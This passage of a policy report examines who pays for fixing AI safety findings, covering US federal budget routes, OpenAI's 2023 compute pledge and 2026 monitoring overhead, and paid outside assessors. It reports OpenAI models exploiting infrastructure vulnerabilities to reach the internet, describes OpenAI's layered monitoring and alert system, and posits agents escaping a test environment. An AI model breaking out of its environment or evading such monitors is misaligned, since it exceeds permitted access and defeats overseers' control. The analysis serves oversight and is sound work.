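The owner should check the contract before looking for money. If the vendor promised that the model would work equally well for applicants of all ages, the vendor may owe the agency a repair.

Otherwise, the programme's managers look for uncommitted money. A manager can often approve a small amount alone, while the programme's executive and the budget office approve larger ones. The decision can take days or weeks, and amending a contract adds more time. Programmes usually have more uncommitted money early in the fiscal year, but Congress may not yet have passed that year's spending laws. Under a stopgap law, agencies generally keep spending at the previous year's rate and may not start new activities. Repairing a system already in use will often count as continuing work, but buying a replacement may not, so the owner should ask the agency's lawyers before describing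 the fix as a new system.

In the example, the Chief AI Officer can contribute very little. If the office spent its entire $270,000, it would cover 15 percent of the cost and have nothing left for salaries. The claims programme can contribute more. The executive frees $600,000 by the middle of January by cancelling a training course and leaving four posts empty. This pays for the test data and for rechecking the flagged claims, which is the part of the fix that helps wrongly flagged applicants soonest. But everyone else who applies for benefits waits longer for a decision, because four fewer people are processing claims.

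A programme can absorb a cost quickly partly because nobody outside it has to agree, but this also means that nobody outside may notice what it gave up. Small agencies also have less to give up. Wang and colleagues, who studied 266 federal agencies, quote the Export-Import Bank's 2024 compliance plan, in which AI projects compete for funds and staff with other priorities, including cybersecurity.

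### Moving money from another purpose

If the programme cannot absorb the whole cost, the agency can take money from elsewhere in its budget. Moving money between activities within one account is called reprogramming. Agencies may generally do this, but the yearly spending laws often require them to notify the appropriations committees in Congress, or get their approval, when the amount exceeds a threshold. Moving money from one account to another is a transfer, which is legal only if a statute specifically allows it. Such statutes usually cap the amount.

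A large reprogramming needs the agreement of the agency's budget office and leadership, usually that of OMB as well, and then that of the committees. The formal notice period is often about 15 days, but the agency first has to settle which programme will lose the money, and this can take much longer. Two to four months is a reasonable planning assumption. If the money is in a different account and no statute allows a transfer, the owner has to wait for Congress to pass one.

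The benefits agency still needs $1.2 million for the contractor. Its budget office proposes taking the money from the call centre's software replacement project, which Congress funds from the same account. The agency's spending law requires 15 days' notice of any shift above $500,000. The argument over the call centre lasts until the end of January, OMB clears the proposal in late February, and the notice period ends in the middle of March. The contractor starts work in April, four months after the finding.

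Meanwhile, callers put up with the old software for another year. The call centre's manager had nothing to do with the faulty model and has good reason to object, as does any member of Congress who pressed for the new software. The budget office might be tempted to split the $1.2 million into three shifts, each below the threshold. That would defeat the purpose of the notice, and the committee would probably be less cooperative the next time the agency needed something.

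### Borrowing from a shared fund

Congress created the Technology Modernization Fund in 2017 to help agencies replace and improve ageing computer systems, and GSA, the government's central purchasing agency, runs it. GAO's *Technology Modernization Fund* (2026) describes how an agency gets money from the fund. The office of the agency's chief financial officer must first agree to the cost and savings estimates in the proposal. A seven-member board, chaired by the federal chief information officer, recommends whether to fund the proposal. Before any transfer, GSA and the agency sign an agreement on how the agency will use and repay the money.

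By June 2025 the fund had put about $1.03 billion into 68 unclassified projects. Five of the awards were for less than $2 million, so a $1.8 million repair is not too small to fund. Only three projects have AI in their names: one on generative AI at the State Department ($18.2 million), one on AI safety at the National Institute of Standards and Technology ($10 million), and one to support processing disability claims at the Social Security Administration ($1,980,560). Together they account for about 3 percent of the money.

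AI has since become a priority for the fund. In July 2026 it gave agencies until 24 July to submit proposals on adopting AI and on speeding up permits (Edwards, 2026, *TMF Seeks Proposals for Federal AI, Permitting Modernization Projects*). On 2 October it announced four awards worth $83 million at the departments of State, Agriculture and Transportation, including money for AI (Will, 2026, *New TMF investments*). If those awards came from the July call, the fund took about ten weeks after the deadline to decide. But the call was for adopting AI, so an agency that wants to repair a model it adopted years ago has to persuade the board that the repair qualifies.

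#### Repaying the fund

The fund lends money to agencies. Under OMB's guidelines, an agency starts repaying within a year of the first transfer and finishes within five years, unless OMB agrees otherwise. Starting in February 2024, GSA required agencies to repay at least half of the money, and in May 2025 it began to give priority to full repayment. It may still consider partial repayment for urgent cybersecurity and modernisation problems.

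Repaying the full $1.8 million over five years would cost the benefits agency $360,000 a year, a third more than the Chief AI Officer's entire budget. Repaying half would still cost $180,000 a year.

Agencies can repay from the savings a project produces, but they owe the money whether or not the savings appear. GAO looked at six completed projects that had expected savings and found four had missed their targets or were not on course to meet them. The Department of Housing and Urban Development expected to save about $48 million by replacing a mainframe system, but in March 2026 its officials said it would save nothing. A repaired screening model may never save money, since the agency will probably pay more claims once the model stops flagging honest applicants. The repayments would then come out of the claims programme's budget until about 2032.

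#### Whether the fund will be open

The fund also needs permission from Congress to make new investments. FedScoop's *Congress tees up spending package to extend TMF authorization through September* reports that this permission expired on 12 December 2025, freezing nearly $200 million for more than a month. Congress then revived the fund until the end of September 2026. *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law* (DiMolfetta, 2026) covers a stopgap bill that included a further extension, which would run to 11 December under the Senate's version.

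The Technology Modernization Fund (TMF) has little left to lend. It had about $200 million in July 2026, which its acting director, Jessie Posilkin, called "quite the drop in the bucket" in FedScoop's *Senate stopgap would extend TMF's new project deadline*. Congress gave it $1 billion in 2021, but both chambers' appropriators propose only $5 million for fiscal 2027, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Appropriators Back $5M in TMF Funding, Match House Proposal*. The White House proposed letting GSA, with OMB's approval, collect up to $100 million that other agencies could no longer commit, according to Federal News Network's *White House asks for record $75.7B for civilian agency IT* (2026). The fund could then lend that money for repairs, but neither chamber's bill adopts the proposal.

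In the example, the agency reports its finding ten days before the fund's authority is due to run out. Suppose Congress renews the authority and the board asks for new proposals in March, with a deadline at the end of the month. A decision ten weeks later would come in early June. The written agreement and the transfer might take until July, seven months after the finding and three months later than with reprogramming. The call centre would get its software on time, but the claims programme would have less to spend for years afterwards.

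### The AI Safety Institute's award

The fund's $10 million award for AI safety went to an institution that had been given tasks before it had a budget. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department a long list of AI tasks, but an executive order cannot appropriate money for them. MeriTalk reports that the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was set up that November to support the department in this work.

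In March 2024, Congress included up to $10 million for the institute in the year's spending bill, according to Best of AI's *As NIST funding challenges persist, Schumer announces $10 million for its AI* (2024), a summary of a VentureBeat report. This was a maximum, so the institute could not be sure of receiving the full amount. The fund's award followed in July, about nine months after the executive order, and equalled that maximum.

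GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) justifies the award by saying that agencies had no standard process for evaluating AI systems before deploying them. The institute would build evaluation tools, test models and safeguards, and issue guidance that every agency could use. GSA expected this work to save the government billions of dollars. A shared fund suits this kind of project because no single agency has much reason to pay for tests that all of them will use. The benefits agency would have a weaker case for funding unless other agencies used the same screening model.

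The award came from the $1 billion that Congress had appropriated in 2021, more than two years before the executive order. By April 2026 the institute, by then renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had received all $10 million and committed $6.2 million, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future*. That pace is not necessarily slow for multi-year research. But the institute was new and prominent and had the president's support, so an ordinary agency office with a faulty model should expect a longer wait.

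### Asking for money in the next budget

Agencies normally send their budget requests to OMB in September, more than a year before the fiscal year they cover. OMB replies around the end of November, and the president sends the budget to Congress in February or later. Both chambers then have to pass a spending bill, and the president has to sign it.

By 1 December 2026, the benefits agency has probably received OMB's reply to its budget request for fiscal 2028, which begins in October 2027. If the agency acts within days, it may be able to add the $1.8 million while it appeals other parts of the reply. The money would then arrive at least ten months after the finding. If the agency misses that chance, the next request is for fiscal 2029, and the wait is at least 22 months.

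Congress often makes the wait longer. It was still working on the final spending bills for fiscal 2026 in January 2026, after a 43-day government shutdown. The Senate's appropriators released their last five bills for fiscal 2027 on 16 November 2026, in the seventh week of that fiscal year. A similar delay in fiscal 2028 could leave the benefits agency without its money until early 2028, since a stopgap law may not cover work that Congress has not yet agreed to fund.

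Asking Congress for money is the only route that can bring the agency new funds, so no existing programme has to lose any. But the repair then competes with everything else the agency wants, including projects that are easier to explain to voters. Congress can also attach conditions to the money. Government Executive (2026) reports that Congress directed $3.4 billion to the Department of Veterans Affairs' electronic health records project in fiscal 2026 but made 30 percent of it depend on several documents and certifications. Among other things, the department had to certify four safe deployments "without any adverse events".

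### What agencies have asked for

Wang and colleagues examined agencies' budget requests for fiscal 2025, the first after the 2023 executive order. They wrote software to collect the documents justifying these requests to Congress and searched by hand for those it missed. They found documents for 240 of the 266 agencies in the study. A second program searched for references to AI, Chief AI Officers, the executive order and OMB's 2024 memorandum on AI. The researchers then checked each reference and noted any amounts.

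Ninety-four agencies discussed AI activities. Sixty of them gave AI its own line in their budget requests, while the other 34 included it in broader technology spending or gave no amount. Eighteen agencies explicitly requested money for the Chief AI Officer. Twenty asked for staff to support the officer, and none except the Defense Department asked for more than nine people.

The Defense Department requested $435 million for its Chief Digital and AI Officer ($386 million for the office's mission and $49 million for its staff). The other agencies that requested money asked for an average of $270,000, the figure used in the benefits example. This comparison overstates the gap in oversight funding, because the Pentagon's office dates from 2022, before agencies had to appoint Chief AI Officers, and does much more than check AI systems. Still, a $1.8 million repair would equal about 0.4 percent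 of the Pentagon office's request and more than six times the average request elsewhere.

The figures have other limits. The 94 agencies are 35 percent of all 266, but 39 percent of those whose documents the researchers found. An agency whose chief information officer is also its Chief AI Officer may pay for AI oversight from the technology budget without mentioning it. The study also counts what agencies requested rather than what they received.

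Timing is probably a bigger problem. The Transportation Department's justification, for instance, is dated 8 March 2024, and OMB issued its memorandum on 28 March. Agencies had seen a draft the previous autumn, but they had to settle most of their requests before they knew the final rules. Some would have asked for more if the rules had come out six months earlier, so the low figures are only weak evidence that agencies didn't care about AI oversight.

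Agencies complained once they had worked out what the rules required. The Commerce Department's September 2024 compliance plan called AI governance "broadly unfunded". Several Chief AI Officers told Wang and colleagues that they lacked the immediate budget or staff for a separate office.

Nobody appears to have repeated the study for a later year, but individual requests suggest that spending on AI is growing. For fiscal 2027 the White House proposed 10.9 percent more for decision intelligence and automation at Veterans Affairs, according to Government Executive's *VA’s FY27 budget proposal seeks funding for additional AI adoption* (2026). The White House also sought $130 million for automation and AI in the department's benefits administration. These figures are for using more AI and do not show how much the department would spend on testing or repairing it. An agency already asking for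 $130 million to automate benefits could include a few percent for repairs. That money would be easier to get at the start than in a separate request after something has gone wrong.

### OMB's instruction to allocate resources

OMB's 2024 memorandum encouraged agencies to request additional resources through the budget process as needed. Its 2025 replacement requires them to "allocate appropriate resources" and, to avoid extra bureaucracy, to use existing tools, processes and resources for AI governance wherever possible. The 2025 instruction is firmer, but it directs agencies to money they already have.

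One argument for making an agency pay for AI safeguards out of its own budget is that it might think harder before buying a risky system. OMB also reviews every agency's budget request, so it can support a request for money needed to comply with OMB's own rules.

An agency with no spare money can comply only by giving up something else. In *Who Governs Government AI?*, Langevin (2026) worries that well-funded agencies will comply while smaller ones struggle, including some whose systems affect poor people most. One of her examples is the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, a small body in the justice system whose AI governance group was still developing its procedures. OMB could reduce the problem by asking each agency to estimate the cost of safeguards for its high-impact systems, then either supporting the funding request or telling the agency what to drop.

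### Putting the cost next to the finding

Federal agencies already track each computer security weakness in a "plan of action and milestones", which links it to a source of money. OMB's 2001 guidance calls for each entry to include the responsible office, an estimate of the funding needed and its expected source. The entry must also state whether the agency expects to reallocate existing money or request new money, and list any obstacles other than funding.

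A model that wrongly flags older applicants does not normally count as a security weakness, so the benefits agency doesn't have to write such an entry, though it would be wise to. The entry would name the claims executive as owner and put the cost at $1.8 million, with $600,000 from the programme's own budget in January and $1.2 million from the call-centre project in March. It should also name the budget official who agreed to each amount. If nobody could fill in the source, the agency would know in December that the promised fix had no funding, instead of finding out when the deadline passed.

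As Langevin notes, OMB's 2025 memorandum requires a cost analysis in the impact assessment for each high-impact AI system. Before it depends on the system, an agency could use this analysis to make a first estimate of the cost of fixing the most likely faults, such as poor accuracy for one group of applicants.

The United Kingdom shows why it helps to record funding across a whole government. In March 2025 the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, which examines public spending, reported in *Use of AI in Government* that about a third of the government's 72 highest-risk old computer systems still had no funding for fixes, even though departments had already identified them as the most dangerous. The committee linked this directly to AI, because ministers wanted departments to adopt AI quickly, but AI needs good data, and much of the government's data was of poor quality and stuck in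 outdated systems. The committee could count the unfunded systems because the government had recorded which ones had money, whereas nobody can make that count for AI findings in the United States.

Congress has made a partial attempt to connect audits to budgets. The Good Accounting Obligation in Government Act (GAO-IG Act), which became law in January 2019, requires agencies to list old audit recommendations in their yearly budget justifications. The list covers public GAO recommendations that have been open, or closed as unimplemented, for at least a year, and public recommendations from the agency's inspector general that are at least a year old and still lack final action. The agency must give a timeline for each recommendation it plans to carry out and a detailed justification for each GAO recommendation it has decided not to carry out.

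This puts unfinished work in front of the people who decide the agency's budget, in the same documents as the request for money, but it does so late. If the benefits agency's inspector general, rather than its AI office, had published the finding on 1 December 2026, the recommendation would be too recent for the February 2027 budget justification. It would first appear in the February 2028 one, fourteen months after the finding, alongside a request for money that the agency could not spend until that October. A finding by the AI office would never appear in a budget justification.

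The act also doesn't require an agency to state what carrying out a recommendation would cost or where the money would come from. A member of Congress can read that an agency will fix its model by September without learning whether anyone has asked for the $1.8 million. Agencies may add both facts to the list, and the appropriations committees could ask them to.

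## Finding the compute, staff and time inside an AI developer

The benefits agency could put a single price on its repair, $1.8 million, and look for that amount. An AI developer usually can't, because it already has the chips and engineers that a safety fix needs. The main loss is the other work those chips and engineers would have done, and that loss is divided among different executives.

### What a fix costs and who controls it

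Fixes use compute for retraining a model, retesting it and running monitors, which are programs (often AI models themselves) that watch another model for dangerous behaviour. Retraining and retesting end, but a monitor uses compute for as long as the model runs. Typically the head of research divides the chips for training and experiments among teams, while a product or infrastructure executive controls the chips that serve customers.

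A safety team with plenty of compute may still wait weeks for an engineer who understands a faulty safeguard or test environment. Those engineers are often the ones who built it, and their managers have already promised their time to other work.

A fix can also delay training or a release. Management normally sets the dates, though a board can intervene. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by Zico Kolter, chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee. He said the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model, and that its requests for more information had delayed others.

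Some fixes need very few resources. In 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported security holes in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. OpenAI fixed them within one business day, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI*. A repair like that doesn't need a funding process, but resources are harder to find when a fix takes enough chips, people or time that another team notices the loss.

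### Four ways to fund a fix

A developer can reserve a fixed share of its compute for safety work, charge each fix to the team whose model caused the finding, keep a central reserve for unexpected findings, or let executives decide case by case.

A reserved share of compute lets a safety team start an experiment without first persuading anyone that it matters. This suits research that takes years, and it helps with hiring because candidates can see that the chips will be there. But the share is fixed before anyone knows how many findings will arrive, so ten percent of compute may be too much in a quiet quarter and far too little after a serious incident. The company also has to decide what counts as safety work. Training a model to refuse requests for malware makes it both safer and a better product, so an executive short of chips can count that training as safety and leave less for other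 safety work.

Charging the team behind the model puts the cost on the people best placed to prevent the next fault. A research group that had to pay for monitoring thousands of agents with internet access might decide that half of them don't need that access. But the group would also have a reason to dispute findings or avoid looking for them. Blame can also be hard to assign. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the company's models exploited vulnerabilities in shared infrastructure to reach the internet. The team testing the models and the team running the infrastructure could each have argued that the other should pay. A company can avoid much of this by charging for use instead of fault, so that each team pays for monitoring in proportion to the model activity it generates, whether or not anyone has found a problem.

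A central reserve works better for faults that no team owns. Suppose one executive holds back 3 percent of the company's chips and can lend out a dozen engineers. A team then loses nothing by reporting a problem, and the owner of the finding knows whom to ask. However, idle chips are expensive, and someone will always want to borrow them. Infrastructure staff can fill the reserve with low-priority jobs that stop as soon as a safety fix needs the space, but engineers are harder to interrupt. A reserve may also make teams a little careless, since the fixes for their mistakes come out of another budget.

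Executives who decide case by case can take steps that a modest reserve could not cover, such as reassigning a whole department or postponing a major release. They can also match the response to the danger. But they tend to favour a launch, which has a date and a revenue forecast, over a finding, which often has only a rough probability of harm. Each request also uses up some of their goodwill toward the person asking, and people stop asking when they expect a refusal.

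A developer could sensibly combine these methods by charging monitoring and other running costs to the teams that use the models, paying for shared or unexpected repairs from a central reserve, and setting aside a share of compute for long-term research. Executives would then need to decide only the cases that delay a release or exhaust the reserve. Under Commitment 8 of the EU code, companies promise appropriate resources to the people responsible for managing risk, and they can use any of these methods to provide them.

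### What responsible-AI staff reported

Before frontier developers had large safety teams, many technology companies employed people to work on "responsible AI", which mostly meant fairness, privacy and harm to users. Two interview studies describe how these employees got the resources they needed.

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues held semi-structured interviews with 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. They asked how companies organised responsible AI work, what hindered it and what the practitioners would prefer. Most commonly, companies acted only when journalists, customers or regulators put pressure on them. Responsibilities were often unclear, and some practitioners did the work on top of their official jobs. Such unofficial work has no budget, and it may count for little in performance reviews.

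Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed 25 people whose jobs included bringing ethical considerations into product development. The interviewees struggled to get attention in companies organised around product launches, and to express their results in the metrics used to set goals and reward staff. Companies frequently reorganised their teams, which broke up the relationships the ethics workers relied on. Few of them could order a product team to change anything, so they depended on persuasion, and those who raised problems took a personal risk.

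The reorganisations make informal funding promises unreliable. A manager who promises two engineers in March may be running a different team by June, and nobody else has agreed to provide them.

The two studies offer evidence of how case-by-case funding fails, but they cannot show how often companies refuse requests for resources. The samples were small, and people with frustrations may have been more willing to take part. Most of the work participants described also concerned ordinary products, where a fix might take a few engineers and better data rather than the retraining of a frontier model.

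### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and by Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over those four years, which seemed to make all this persuasion unnecessary. No other frontier developer had made such a specific public promise of resources for safety.

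Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes struggled for compute. TechCrunch reported, citing a person from the team, that OpenAI had often refused requests for even a fraction of the promised compute. About half a dozen people familiar with the team told Fortune that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20 percent. OpenAI disbanded the team that month and said it would integrate the work into its wider research.

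That summer Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reaffirmed that at least 20 percent of the company's computing resources would go to safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*. Leike had earlier said the company was not keeping its commitment. Altman's post said the compute would go to safety efforts across the whole company. The original announcement had promised it to a specific team under named leaders, and by then that team no longer existed.

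The evidence that OpenAI kept the team short of resources is fairly strong, although most of it comes from unnamed people and a leader who had just resigned over disagreements with the company. Their accounts agree, and OpenAI, which had the allocation records, published no figures contradicting them.

It is harder to say whether OpenAI broke its promise, because the promise had no schedule. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of compute by July 2023, and so owed 20 units by July 2027. The team might reasonably have expected five units a year, but OpenAI could have kept its promise by supplying one unit a year for three years and seventeen in the last. So in May 2024, ten months in, no one could prove from the wording alone that the company was behind.

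The phrase "secured to date" also fixed the amount at the 2023 level. If OpenAI had 1,000 units by 2027, the promised 20 would be only 2 percent of the total. Altman's version is 20 percent of everything OpenAI has, which might be far more than 20 units, but the company would divide it among many teams and decide for itself which of their work counted as safety work.

OpenAI did not regularly publish how much compute it had allocated, so outsiders could not check whether it was keeping its promise. They could not enforce the promise either. Leike could ask for the chips, complain and finally leave. To make such a pledge checkable, a developer would have to commit to a specific number of chip-hours each quarter and define which work counts. It would also have to publish how much compute its safety teams requested, received and used, and let someone outside the company inspect the records.

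### What OpenAI and Anthropic committed in 2026

On 18 August 2026, after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI published *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, which estimates that one safeguard, monitoring, takes "roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored". Inference means running a model rather than adjusting it through training. Reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, includes a great deal of inference because the model has to attempt the tasks.

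The 20 percent is relative to the compute used by the activity being monitored, and it varies a lot between workloads. It is not a fifth of OpenAI's total compute, and it is unrelated to the 20 percent pledged in 2023. A spokesperson told The Register that the overhead reflects internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

The new system begins with detectors that use little compute and inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or small piece of text, it produces. Suspicious cases go to automated investigators that use progressively more compute to examine what the model did with its tools, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams,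 which must stop the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The 20 percent does not include the wages of the people who answer those pages.

Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitors on the work it considered riskiest, which was internal use of its frontier models and frontier reinforcement learning. It had left some training and testing with tools unmonitored. In its technical report on the breach, OpenAI concluded that the guardrails in its public products would have detected the incident as unsafe. So at least part of the fix was to extend existing protection to more of its own research. OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and tests with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and all use of its more powerful Astra model with tools.

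The work also took engineers and time. OpenAI acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from rebuilding the environments in which it trains and tests models, and it paused some training for two weeks. In August a significant number of research workloads had still not moved to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, giving it priority for engineers' time while other teams waited. Business Today quotes Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, as saying that however long it takes to meet the new requirements, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads".

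In effect, OpenAI made the teams whose work needed the safeguards bear the delay. This gives a research team a strong reason to help with the migration, although a team that had never caused trouble could wait as long as one that had.

Investigating the incident was a separate expense. Outside experts estimated that the compute for it cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of compute to help build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. That is more than six times the highest estimate for the investigation. None of the four funding methods has an obvious place for a claim by an outsider harmed by the fault, so such a claim would probably go straight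 to the executives.

On 31 August, Anthropic said that about 150 product engineers had moved to work on security, reliability and privacy. Assuming each engineer costs $500,000 a year, which is not Anthropic's figure, the group costs $75 million a year. But Anthropic was already paying them, so it mainly gave up their product work. Some of the reliability work, such as keeping the service running for customers, may have little to do with safety findings.

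Neither company discloses enough to show how much of its resources goes to safety. OpenAI has given a percentage but not the amount of compute it applies to, and Anthropic has given a headcount of 150 but not how many people do each of the three kinds of work. Neither publishes the share of its total compute that goes to safety work, the requests its executives refuse, or the budgets that pay for the fixes. The August figures are more informative than the 2023 pledge in one respect, because they describe what the companies said they had already done.

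### An invented example: monitoring or a two-week pause

Suppose a developer spends $50 million a month running a fleet of models for research and training. Its safety team discovers that AI agents can escape from the environment where the company tests them. Engineers can rebuild the environment over three months while the fleet keeps running under a monitor, or they can switch off the fleet and finish in two weeks.

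Monitoring at 20 percent costs $10 million a month, or $30 million over the three months. Switching off the fleet for 14 days of a 30-day month wastes about $23.3 million if the company still has to pay for the chips and cannot use them for anything else. The pause is cheaper on these figures, but if it also delays a new model that would bring in $60 million a month, two weeks of lost sales add $28 million and bring its total to $51.3 million.

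| Cost | Amount | Whose budget bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring for three months | $30 million | The head of research, if teams pay for the monitoring they use; the head of safety, if it comes from a reserved share; the executive in charge of the central reserve, if the company has one and uses it |
| Idle chips for two weeks | $23.3 million | The head of research, who loses two weeks of planned experiments |
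| Sales lost to the delay | $28 million | The head of product, who misses a revenue target |

Monitoring would cost the company as a whole $21.3 million less than the pause. But if teams pay for the monitoring they use, the head of research would lose $30 million to monitoring and $23.3 million to the pause, and so has a reason to argue for the pause. The head of product would pay nothing for monitoring, and so has a strong reason to argue against the pause.

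Paying from a reserved share causes a different problem, which is that the share may be too small. If the head of safety controls 15 percent of the fleet, worth $7.5 million a month, the monitor alone costs more than that. The safety team would have to stop all its experiments and still ask for another $2.5 million. In this example, an executive above all three managers should decide using the whole table, then adjust their budgets and targets accordingly.

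The result depends on the assumptions. If the company cannot get more chips, monitoring has to fit inside the existing $50 million a month. The models can then do $41.7 million of work, and monitoring that work uses the other $8.3 million. The company pays nothing extra, but research slows by a sixth. If only 40 percent of the fleet uses tools and needs either a monitor or a pause, the cost of monitoring falls to $12 million and the cost of idle chips to $9.3 million. Lost sales stay at $28 million if the new model is part of that 40 percent, and fall to zero if it isn't.

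The table also leaves out the harm an escaped agent could do to other people, which is the reason for the fix. Monitoring reduces that risk while the agents keep running, whereas switching off the fleet removes it until the fleet starts again.

### Who pays outside assessors

When an outside assessor finds a problem, both the assessment and the fix have to be paid for. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) sets out the company's policy on paying for the assessment. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, free use of its models, or both. Some decline it. OpenAI says that payment never depends on the results.

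OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire continue the practice of supplying resources as well as access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms. Transluce, a nonprofit, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. It takes no payment for itself or its staff, but OpenAI pays for the compute and provides devices and a workspace. METR has long said that it takes no money from AI companies for its evaluations, although it uses free compute credits.

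An assessor that refuses a developer's cash but uses its compute is still open to influence, because it can run only the experiments for which the developer provides enough compute. There may be no practical alternative, since testing an unreleased model requires the developer's own systems. Transluce's safeguard is to report publicly what access it requested and what OpenAI declined. Any assessor could do the same for compute.

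According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. OpenAI supplies the tools and compute for the tests. Apollo became a public benefit corporation in 2026 and offers Watcher, a tool for monitoring AI agents (Apollo Research, *About Apollo*). A finding that OpenAI's monitoring is weak could therefore help Apollo's business. That interest doesn't make such a finding wrong, but readers should know about it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

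Goodfire's role is closer to a contractor's. Its researchers will use Goodfire's own platform to study the inside of OpenAI's models and help debug training. The blogger thezvi makes the same comparison in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, though he welcomes the arrangement. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who can start on a fix at once, but this makes the arrangement weaker as independent oversight.

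Other money is available for assessment. The funder Open Philanthropy paid for several tests of what AI agents can do, and the British and American government institutes have since used some of them on frontier models before release. AVERI, which promotes auditing of frontier developers, refuses cash from those companies and their executives but accepts free use of their models, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, has suggested that the industry pool its funding for audits. This would weaken the financial tie between an auditor and the company it examines, though the industry would still be paying.

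Assessors can run short of staff and time too. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that three outside researchers, two of them from METR, spent six days on site over three visits to investigate the Hugging Face breach. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'. More days and people would have cost very little compared with the $4 million to $15 million that experts estimated for OpenAI's own investigation.

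#### Publication and the duty to respond

The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in 2025 required assessors to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing, and treated results from unreleased models as confidential. The 2026 terms give assessors more control over what they publish. Transluce controls the content of its report, though OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Apollo will publish two reports, and has said that OpenAI may not request a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Both organisations can tell readers how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

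OpenAI can also have time to fix a fault before the public learns of it. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes this as one of the principles the company published in September. A fixed period before publication is common in computer security, where it gives a software company time to write a patch and a reason to hurry. It works less well when the assessor can never publish the finding. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so OpenAI faces no public deadline for fixing faults in those models. The Safety and Security Committee will, however, receive Transluce's complete findings.

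A right to publish findings does not guarantee a response to them. Neither the 2025 excerpts nor Transluce's published terms, which cover access, pay, staffing, disputes and publication, include a duty to act on a finding or even reply to one. OpenAI's protocols for the four assessments have six headings, and none of them is remediation. Under the terms that OpenAI and Transluce have made public, OpenAI provides the compute to find a problem and decides whether to spend anything on fixing it.

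The assessors are also unlikely to learn why a fix has stalled. According to thezvi, none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. A refused request for chips would probably appear in those messages or be known to the employee who made it. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

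Before releasing its gpt-oss models in 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous someone could make them by retraining them for harmful purposes. The tests required more computing infrastructure than most outside organisations have, so OpenAI asked assessors to review its methods instead of repeating the experiments. It then recorded which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others.

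A contract could require that practice without giving the assessor control of the developer's budget. For example, the developer would have to reply to each finding within 30 days, in the way federal managers reply to an audit, and name the compute and engineers it had assigned to any fix. The assessor could then publish the reply alongside the finding, or report that the developer had not replied.

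## Deciding what happens while a fix is unfunded

On 1 December 2026 the benefits agency learns that its claim-screening model wrongly flags many applicants over seventy as likely frauds. Even if the agency takes money from the call centre, the contractor won't start work until April. A six-month rebuild would then finish in October, so the agency must decide what the model will do for the ten months until then. AI developers face the same decision whenever a fix must wait for engineers or compute, though they usually wait only weeks.

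### Four choices

The agency can stop the system, restrict it, waive the requirement it fails to meet, or accept the risk and keep operating it. A waiver is formal permission not to meet a particular requirement, usually for a limited time. Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by an authorised person to keep operating with a known shortfall. It does not lift the requirement, so an official can accept a risk and still be breaking a rule.

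Suppose the agency receives 20,000 claims a month, 5,000 of them from people over seventy. The model wrongly flags 400 of those older applicants each month, and a flagged claim takes six weeks longer. Checking a claim by hand costs $15 in staff time.

| Choice | What happens to claims | Monthly cost to the agency | Who else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Staff check all 20,000 by hand | $300,000 | Every applicant, if there are too few staff |
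| Restrict | Staff check the 5,000 claims from older applicants and the model screens the rest | $75,000 | Older applicants, if there are too few staff |
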